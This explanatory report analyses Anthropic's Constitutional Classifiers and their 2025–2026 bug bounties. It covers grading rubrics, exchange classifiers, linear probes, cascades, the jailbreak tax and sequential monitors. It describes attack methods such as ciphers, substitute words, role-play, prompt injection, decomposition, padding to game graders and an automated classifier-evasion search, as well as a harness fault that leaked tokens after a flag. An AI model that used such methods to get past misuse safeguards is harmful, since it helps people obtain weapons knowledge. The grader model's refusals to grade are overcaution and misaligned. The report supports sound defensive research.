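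Anthropic's 2025 output classifier couldn't make this mistake because it wasn't given the question. For the same reason, it could miss an answer written in code words that the user had set up in advance. The second generation of the system evaluates the question and answer together.

Researchers disagree about whether a filter should decide at every token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an openly available filter that classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial. *SentGuard* (2026) argues that single tokens carry too little meaning, which makes decisions unstable and false alarms frequent, and proposes judging complete sentences instead. Its filter caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.4% on its own test data. The running maximum partly addresses this objection because it heavily penalizes isolated false alarms in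 training.

### How much harmful text gets out before the block

A filter that recognises a harmful answer only at its last sentence could score perfectly in a test on complete answers but would be nearly useless in practice, because the user would already have seen the rest. Sharma and colleagues checked for this with 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. When the output classifier blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token where the score crossed the threshold, and a language model compared the text up to that point with a helpful-only model's answer. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the user would already have received harmful information.

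Late blocks must make up more than 1.17% of the answers that the output classifier stopped, because the input classifier had already blocked some of the 10,000 attempts. Adding the 330 attempts that neither classifier blocked gives at most 447 in which harmful text reached the user, or about 4.5% of all attempts. The true number is probably lower, since some unblocked answers may have been harmless. The check also depends on a language model's judgement of whether a fragment contained enough to matter.

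### The test on unfamiliar attacks

For the main automated test, Sharma and colleagues chose ten questions about chemical weapons and wrapped them in many combinations of attack techniques. Some techniques came from published research, some came from Anthropic's own red teaming, and others were text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They discarded prompts so garbled that even a helpful-only model gave no harmful answer. They set aside 5,681 of the remaining attempts that used techniques absent from the transformations in the training data, including some designed to get around classifiers.

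An attempt counted as a success if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics that a helpful-only model typically covers, with a minimum of two, and if a language model confirmed that the answer addressed the question. Before grading, another model translated disguised answers back into plain English. Because the topic threshold is low, the success rate includes many answers that lack details a novice would need.

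Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers blocked 14% of the attempts. With the classifiers, it blocked over 95%, and the attackers' success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions. (The paper reports these results for held-out attacks, whereas Sharma and colleagues attribute them in the accompanying blog post to a set of 10,000 synthetic prompts, so the exact size of the test is unclear.)

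Sharma and colleagues also tested a simpler filter, the full-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet following written instructions. They tried it with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples. All three variants caught fewer attacks, refused more ordinary conversations and cost more to run than the team's trained Haiku classifiers.

The test has some weaknesses. The attacks were new, but they all concerned the same ten questions. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, so the attacks may not have been entirely new to the system as a whole. However, with only two thresholds to adjust, there is little room for overfitting.

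They also note that the output classifiers did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. One reason they suggest is that the output classifier never reads the prompt, so the disguises were new only to the input classifier. Another is that the more elaborate disguises often damaged the model's answer and made it look suspicious.

A more basic limitation is that the prompts are fixed, while human attackers can learn from failed attempts and change theirs. One attacker found a universal jailbreak in the public contest of February 2025.

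### False positives and computing costs

When Sharma and colleagues ran the improved classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points. This was 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. But a random sample contains few conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers did worse on those.

| Harmless text | Share that the classifiers blocked |
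|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions | 1.50% |
| Real user conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test | 26.05% |

(The figures for conversations count only refusals beyond those of the guarded model itself. In the chemistry conversations, the model refused 3.6% without any help, so the classifiers nearly doubled the total.)

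The filter could therefore block about one in four of a working chemist's hardest questions, while the average user would hardly notice it. Sharma and colleagues attribute these errors to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical chemistry, citing as evidence that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at the same level of robustness. But better understanding can help only where the harmless question differs from the harmful one.

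Widening the constitution also raises the false-positive rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%, far below the earlier 44% but several times the rate for chemical weapons alone.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They based this on Anthropic's public prices and 1,000 real exchanges, with inputs averaging about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. Each classifier reads its part of the exchange and writes almost nothing, so about 97% of the added cost comes from reading inputs. The estimate assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, when it is complete, so it only approximates the cost of the streaming system.

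In 2025 Sharma and colleagues described these drawbacks as small enough for practical use, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* says that they limited how far Anthropic could deploy the system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that false positives had fallen to a tenth of their original level. For the second generation, Anthropic reports, again from its own measurements, a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries and about 1% additional computation.

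## The 2025 bounties for a universal jailbreak

The prompts in the automated test could not adapt to the filters, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. It ran an invitation-only trial, whose results it published in early 2025, and a public demonstration that February. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the trial, but one team found one in the demonstration.

Both were bug bounties, a computer security practice in which a company pays outsiders to find and report flaws. Anthropic announced the trial on 8 August 2024, as Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported, and planned to contact the chosen applicants that autumn, so most of the attacks in the trial probably date from late 2024.

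### How to tell a universal jailbreak from a lucky answer

Attackers who can choose their own question will choose one where the filter is weak, and their success is little evidence that the attack would work on other questions. Anthropic's call for applicants, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, therefore defined a jailbreak as universal if it got answers to a set number of specific harmful questions. In the trial, everyone worked on the same ten questions about CBRN weapons, which Anthropic had selected so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves.

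The test must also measure how detailed an answer is, because a vague answer is of little use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues graded each answer with a rubric, a list of topics that a full answer would cover. They made and used the rubric in four steps.

1. A helpful-only model answers the question five times.
2. A language model picks out the key technical phrases in each answer and groups them by topic. An answer typically has between 8 and 18 topics.
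3. A language model merges the five lists into one rubric, keeping what the answers have in common.
4. A language model reads the attacker's answer and awards a point for every topic on which the answer contains at least one of the phrases.

Let $\alpha$ be the average number of points that the helpful-only answers earn. In the trial, an attacker's answer passed if it earned at least $\lceil \alpha/2 \rceil$ points (half the average, rounded up). One question had a rubric of twelve topics and a pass mark of five, so the helpful-only answers must have averaged more than eight points and at most ten.

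This score measures how closely an answer resembles what an unguarded model would have written, whether or not the unguarded answer is correct. It suits a test of safeguards, which are meant to withhold what an unguarded model would reveal, but it is a poor measure of danger. "Half the detail" means half the topics, and the missing half may include something the procedure can't work without.

### The invitation-only trial

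About 800 people applied. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, scored their written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of them high scorers. Most had some jailbreaking experience. Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

Participants tried to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by the prototype classifiers, and Anthropic told them how the system worked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions the report answered at half detail. For most of the trial, participants learned which of their answers had passed, though not the scores, and could resubmit once. Anthropic paid $95,000 over about two months.

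To estimate the effort, Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into periods of equal length and counted a period as working time if the participant sent at least one query in it. They chose the period length that made the estimated hours best match those that 69 participants reported in a survey. They estimated a total of 4,720 hours, or roughly 26 hours per active participant, with a 90% interval for the total from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to overstate their hours in surveys.

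Participants submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28 of them (17 as not applicable, nine for attacking the wrong subject and two because a resubmission had replaced them) and analysed the other 85.

- **At half the detail,** no report answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six.
- **At the full detail of a helpful-only model,** no report answered more than five. The best participant answered six across all reports combined, which is where the 60% in the fifty-step calculation comes from.

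Requiring answers to all ten questions is stricter than Sharma and colleagues' own definition, which requires only the vast majority. Nine reports contained answers to seven, eight or nine questions at half detail, and some of these would arguably qualify if half the detail were enough. The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore depends mostly on the full-detail result.

But Anthropic paid the same for half the detail as for all of it, so participants had no financial reason to seek more than half. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found more powerful attacks with a sufficient incentive. Payments averaged an estimated $20 per hour, which is low for skilled work.

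### Points for the wrong answers

The grading also had a fault that made the attackers look more successful than they were. In the highest-scoring reports, participants mostly either rewrote a harmful question so that it mentioned only something innocuous, or got the model to write at great length so that its answer would contain many of the rubric's phrases.

The grader was vulnerable to both. It had instructions to award a point for a phrase even if the phrase was hidden in irrelevant text. The rule made sense because attackers do hide harmful answers that way, but it also rewards padding. Unlike the trial, the later automated test included a final check by a language model that the answer addressed the original question.

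One answer earned eight points out of twelve without naming the dangerous substance. An answer from the helpful-only model earned ten. Another submission got exactly the five points it needed by combining answers to four prompts, two of which contributed nothing. Sharma and colleagues read many of the high-scoring answers and judged that they gave too little context for anyone to act on them.

That judgement is plausible for a novice, who would not know which parts of a general description apply to the forbidden case. It is less convincing for someone with some training. Harmless-looking answers can add up, as Brown and colleagues found with decomposition, which some participants in the trial also used. So attackers probably obtained less than the scores suggest, but it is hard to say how much less.

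None of the best reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers and leave the harmful intent visible. Participants could get high scores only by disguising or changing the question, which suggests that the classifiers dealt well with openly harmful requests.

### Other reasons for caution

The prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocked everything would have had a perfect result in this trial, so the trial is evidence that a very strict filter can withstand skilled attackers for two months. It is much weaker evidence that a filter customers would tolerate could do the same.

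The questions also varied widely in difficulty. At half detail, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. At most four reports could therefore have answered all ten, and different questions could have changed the result. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a malicious person would need answered. In a real project, failing to get an answer can stop an attacker only if the project depends on it.

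One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the software around the classifiers. After the output classifier had flagged an answer, the user could still receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which had recognised the harm. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker can exploit a fault in any component, and this one briefly offered a way through the whole system. The researchers conclude that red teamers should test the deployment software as well.

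### What each layer stopped

The replay of a random tenth of the trial's prompts also gives a comparison of the layers of defence. An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it reached half the detail. (The right-hand column is arithmetic on their rounded figures.)

| System | Successful prompts | Compared with the helpful-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% | 100% |
| Model with safety training | 14% | 88% |
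| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | 13% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 3% |

The helpful-only figure is low because participants had often changed the question to get past the filters, and some prompts were presumably experiments. Someone with access to the helpful-only model would ask the question directly and nearly always get a full answer. The right-hand column is therefore a better guide to the effect of each layer.

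That column also explains why two results seem to disagree. Safety training alone let through 14% of the prompts here but 86% in the automated test, which left out prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model. Dividing by 16% makes a similar correction and brings the results close together, at 88% here and 86% in the automated test with safety training alone, and 3% and 4.4% with both classifiers. The match is partly luck, because the two tests used different questions, classifiers and pass marks.

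The improved classifiers for the same broad subject let even fewer of these prompts through, and they blocked only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. This partly answers the objection that the prototype was too strict to use. However, Sharma and colleagues point out that nobody had designed the prompts to defeat the newer classifiers.

A low success rate per prompt also doesn't imply a low success rate per attacker. At 0.5%, one prompt in two hundred gets through, and a determined person can easily send that many. Most of these successes will be isolated answers, but the attacker learns what works from each one and may develop it into a general method.

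### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anybody could use Anthropic's website to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers. The task had eight levels, each requiring a detailed answer to a question about chemical weapons. An automatic grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

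In an update to their blog post, Sharma and colleagues report that 13,960 people tried the demonstration and spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on it. Their main figures cover only the 339 people who passed at least one level. This group held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours, an average of nearly 900 chats per person.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. On 9 February, according to The Decoder (2025), Anthropic's Jan Leike announced that one person had passed every level but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later credited a universal jailbreak to the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova. A longer contest would probably have produced more successes, since these all came near the end.

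Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four winners. HackerOne, the company that helped Anthropic run both bounties, explains in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the two winners whose methods clearly did not qualify as universal had passed with several separate jailbreaks. In the trial, a report's score was the number of questions it answered. In this challenge, Anthropic also examined whether each winner had really used a single method.

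The most successful participants used ciphers and other encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for telltale words, and prompt injection (inserting text that tries to override the model's instructions). Some of these are more worrying than the paraphrases in the trial. A paraphrase that removes the harmful meaning tends to remove the useful answer too, but someone who knows the cipher or the substitute words can turn the answer back into plain language. The output classifier wasn't given the question, so it could easily miss such an answer, and the input classifier evidently didn't block every attempt to set up a cipher.

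The grader made mistakes here too, though they seem to have mattered little. The grader, a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question, and most users then ran it again. Sharma and colleagues estimate that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and they rechecked the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

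### Why only one of the tests found a universal jailbreak

The paper's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is about the invitation-only trial, and Anthropic published it before the demonstration ended. In a later post on the second generation of classifiers, Anthropic wrote that participants in a bug bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. Anthropic must have meant the demonstration, so both statements are correct.

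| | Invitation-only trial | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Duration | About two months | About a week |
| Participants | 183 active | 339 who passed a level |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, with one retry | Automatic grader |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

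Several of these differences made the demonstration easier to beat. A participant who learns immediately whether an answer is good enough can try many more variations than one who has to submit a report and wait. Eight questions about one kind of weapon are probably more alike than ten about four kinds, so a single method is more likely to work on all of them. The classifiers also differed. The blog post doesn't identify the version used in the demonstration, but the demonstration's narrow subject matches the improved classifiers, which blocked far less than the prototype and may have been easier to jailbreak.

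Chance could also explain the difference. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours of work. The probability of finding none in 4,720 hours would then be

$$e^{-4720/3700} \approx 0.28$$

So if both systems had been equally strong, the trial would still have had more than a 25% chance of finding nothing. This estimate is rough, because one person's hour of work is not equivalent to another's and a rate based on a single success is very uncertain. Still, these results are not good evidence that the prototype was harder to break than the system in the demonstration.

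Only one of 339 people found a universal jailbreak, which shows that finding one took a lot of effort. But the fifty-step calculation holds only if universal jailbreaks are far rarer than that. If one attacker in 339 has one, the reduction can be at most 339-fold.

However, the jailbreak might have failed on a ninth question, and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In May 2025, Anthropic invited researchers to attack an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It raised the top reward for a universal jailbreak to $25,000, according to its post *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

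## A second generation that reads question and answer together

The first Constitutional Classifiers judged the user's question and the model's answer separately, and attackers learned to disguise harmful content so that neither looked harmful alone. The system was also expensive to run and blocked too many harmless requests. In January 2026 Anthropic described a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Cunningham and colleagues built the new system in stages and had people attack each version before they added the next part.

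### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier judges an answer together with the question that produced it. It first reads the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did, then rescores the exchange after each batch of tokens the guarded model writes. Code words in an answer hide much less when the classifier has also read the message that defined them, and a disguised question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to answer it.

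Cunningham and colleagues ran their existing input classifier, a retrained Claude 3.5 Haiku, on whole exchanges, which needed no new training method. The safeguards still used 50% more computation than the system they compared it with, because that system had used a model smaller than Haiku to read the answers.

In the tests, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants found 13 such attacks in about 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Anthropic's statement that the exchange classifier cut successful attacks by more than half refers to this 53% drop in the rate per attempt.

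Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on these four. Only one team had found a universal jailbreak in the earlier bounties, so the first-generation design was weaker than those bounties suggested. One attack on the exchange classifier also got answers to all eight questions, but it took 100 hours to develop.

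The comparison has two weaknesses. The systems guarded different models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4), though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. The comparison also rests on only fifteen vulnerabilities. If the two systems had been equally easy to attack, two or fewer of the fifteen would still have come from attempts on the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

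### Escalating instead of refusing

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one screens all traffic, and a larger one checks only what the small one flags. A flag from the first stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the first stage's false alarm rate can be high.

If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange and passes a share $f$ of the traffic to a second stage that costs $c_2$, the average cost per exchange is

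$$C = c_1 + f \cdot c_2$$

The costs in this table are illustrative, but the shares of escalated traffic are close to the real ones. The last row replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Large classifier reads everything | 30 | 30 |
| Small classifier screens first | 10 + 0.10 × 30 | 13 |
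| Linear probe screens first | 0.01 + 0.055 × 30 | 1.66 |

In the second row, the first stage accounts for 77% of the total, as it did in Anthropic's cascade. Escalating half as much traffic would reduce the total only from 13 to 11.5. Reducing it much further required a first stage that adds far less to the total. Once the first stage adds almost nothing, the total is nearly proportional to the share of traffic it escalates.

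Anthropic's cascade took 5.4 times less compute to run than the exchange classifier. The two-stage arrangement accounts for only part of this saving, because the second stage used a more efficient classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, that cut compute threefold by itself.

A cascade also has a weakness that a single classifier lacks, because the second stage never examines an attack that gets past the first. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections, which meant escalating about 10% of ordinary traffic. Participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier.

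Nobody in the bounty programme got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. Expert red teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody succeeds is therefore weak evidence about what the best-equipped attackers can do.

### The linear probe

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. These carry information about the text so far, and the model has to compute them anyway. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. If $\psi_t$ stands for the activations of all layers at token $t$, $W$ for the weights and $b$ for a constant, the probe's raw score is

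$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

A raw score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. During training, the probe's score at each position is therefore the average over the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$:

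$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

When scores are averaged over sixteen tokens, a single high score has little effect, but a harmful passage raises the average because it usually produces high scores at many tokens in a row. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well in the tests.

To keep the training loss from raising the scores of harmless openings, as an ordinary loss does, Cunningham and colleagues give each position a weight that grows with its score:

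$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The label $y$, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ and the penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ are the same as in the first generation's loss, and $T$ is now the number of tokens in the whole exchange. The weights $w_t$ sum to 1. The number $\tau$, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. With a very large $\tau$, every position would count equally.

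Suppose the probe gives three positions the smoothed scores −3, −3 and 3. The third position then receives 99.5% of the weight.

| True label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with score-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the alarm at the third position is correct, and the low scores before it add almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, that alarm is false and accounts for most of the loss. This matches how the probe is used, since one alarm is enough to stop an answer.

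The running maximum in the first generation's loss had a similar purpose, but it corrected only one token at a time. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, combining smoothing with score-based weights worked better than using either alone. The combination also worked better than the running maximum, whether or not the maximum was introduced gradually. In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the sixteen-token window. Each new score updates the average, so the system has to store only one number.

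Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had never used for training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the retrained Haiku 4.5, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other two did. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, even after harmful text had appeared, so the true success rate may be higher.

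### Combining the two scores

In the final system, the probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision on an escalated exchange depends on a weighted average of the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks at scores above zero. A chemistry student's question that gets 2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier ends up at −0.7, and the student gets an answer. A disguised attack that gets 2 and −1 ends up at 0.65, and the system blocks it, although the classifier alone would have let it through. (These scores are invented.)

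Averaging two classifiers' scores helps when they make different mistakes. On the red teamers' exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for that comparison on the test data, which usually makes results look better than they should. It probably had little effect here, because equal weights worked nearly as well.

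Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about cost in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and runs a language model only when the score is in between. It made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has put such probes into its Gemini products.

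They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages over a whole prompt can miss a short harmful passage in a long text, so some of their designs use the highest score instead.

The two companies differ on how much protection a probe gives against a determined attacker. Anthropic argues that it is much easier for an attacker to trick a model's output than to manipulate its internal representations. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their results don't directly contradict Anthropic's claim, because their probes read only the user's input and concern a different kind of misuse. But the results are a reason not to rely on that claim.

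A newer method also reuses the guarded model's computation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic asks Claude for a short safety assessment after each response. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since the assessment comes after the response, it can alert Anthropic to misuse but can't block that response.

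### Results of the full system

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost of safeguards | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
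|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

(The cost column sets the separate classifiers at 100.)

The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but it also received the fewest attempts, at 198,000. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the separate classifiers. At that rate, there is about a one-in-three chance that they would have found none in 198,000 attempts on the separate classifiers.

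However, Anthropic raised the top reward for the later participants to $35,000, paid extra for answers with at least three quarters as much detail as an unguarded model's, and gave participants old questions and grading rubrics to practise on. An attempt in the later programme was therefore probably a harder test than one in the earlier programme.

The saving in computation is much clearer. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less computation to run but needs the same classifier.

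The refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode, scoring the traffic without blocking anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic reports this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about a third relative to the updated version of the separate classifiers in the table, and the cascade without the probe refused even fewer queries.

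Stricter settings can make refusals much more common. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026, Fable 5's original filters moved a user to a less capable model just for asking "What is protein?"

### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

Disguising a request can make the guarded model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks of the kind that had defeated the first generation. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right when asked plainly, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, compared with 25% for random guessing.

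In a long process, such a loss would restore some of the protection that a universal jailbreak removes. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers and the model is as accurate on them as on GPQA. The chance of getting all ten right is then about 5% without a jailbreak, 0.08% under the milder attack and 0.001% under the other.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave this loss its usual name in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, because those answers are easy to check and few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct. They then jailbroke the models with eight attacks and measured the share of the original accuracy that was lost, which ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The attacks with the largest losses used another language model to rewrite the prompt. There was no clear relation between how often an attack got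 past the refusals and how much accuracy was lost, so an attacker can look for one that often succeeds and loses little accuracy.

Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. But in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models lost less. They tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of biology and science questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The table shows their results on GPQA Diamond. The last column is calculated from those results for a project that needs ten correct answers.

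| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy under 28 jailbreaks | Reduction in the chance of ten correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 150-fold |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 15-fold |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 7-fold |
| Opus 4.6, highest effort | 92.4% | 87.3% | 1.8-fold |

The choice of attacks probably explains part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. A better model reads ciphers more reliably, but it may not be able to recover information lost when a question is rewritten. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten prompting methods for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

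Jailbreaks still reduce the model's ability on some tasks. On planning multi-step DNA cloning, which is closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy from 97.0% to 73.2%. In a preliminary test, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 worked through open-ended biology tasks with tools, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. But the loss from individual jailbreaks ranged from under 2% to over 75%, and an attacker needs only the one with the smallest loss. Zhu and colleagues also expect that a more sophisticated attacker might preserve more of the model's ability in such tasks.

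Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the most important question is how much the remaining ones reduce the model's capability. Some elaborate ciphers evaded the deployed biology classifier on 52% to 92% of a set of harmful questions, but lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that searches for text to get questions past a classifier, evaded it on 92% to 100% and lowered accuracy by less than 5%. Versions that evaded the classifier more thoroughly did no more damage to the answers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases for the most capable models should not count on jailbreaks making the answers worse.

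They scored these attacks with the deployed exchange classifier, so the result doesn't show how often the attacks would get past the probe. Still, within months of announcing that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its new system, Anthropic had published evidence of an automated attack that defeats one of the system's main components and barely reduces the model's competence.

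## Monitors that follow a whole conversation

An attacker can split a harmful project into requests that look harmless and need no disguise, so even an exchange classifier may not flag any of them. A sequential monitor is a stateful monitor that rereads the whole conversation each time something is added.

Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how much the history can add. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is pursuing a harmful project, and that each request in the project is five times as common among such users as among everybody else. By Bayes' rule, each request then multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by five:

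$$\text{odds after } k \text{ requests} = \frac{1}{99{,}999} \times 5^k$$

The chance that the user is malicious is about one in 20,000 after one request, which is too low to justify blocking, but it rises to 44% after seven requests.

This calculation overstates the monitor's performance because it treats the requests as independent evidence. An honest chemist who asks one such question will probably ask related ones too, so the seventh request adds less evidence than the first. An attacker can also open a new conversation for each request. Brown and colleagues point out that a monitor that scores one context at a time cannot detect a task spread out in this way.

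### A dataset of tasks in pieces

Chen, Joshi and colleagues built the DecomposedHarm dataset to test such monitors (*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, 2025). Part of it concerns agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email and web search. For this part, they took harmful tasks from an existing collection, AgentHarm, and turned each into an ordered list of requests that seem harmless on their own, and people checked the results.

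Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) reuse the agent tasks in a larger benchmark from the University of Oxford, described in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They count 582 harmful lists of requests and 583 harmless ones of the same form. Each harmful list has between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable. In 479 of the harmful lists, that is the last request.

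Chen and colleagues' monitor is an ordinary language model with a prompt. It reads the growing list of inputs, but not the assistant's replies, and estimates the probability that the user is trying to do something harmful. The simplest prompt asks only for this number. Three others also include either a list of harm categories, eight worked examples of decomposed questions, or eight worked examples of agent tasks. Each of these four prompts also has a version that asks for step-by-step reasoning first. A ninth prompt asks for up to five hypotheses about the user's goal, with a probability of harm for each, and the highest becomes the monitor's estimate.

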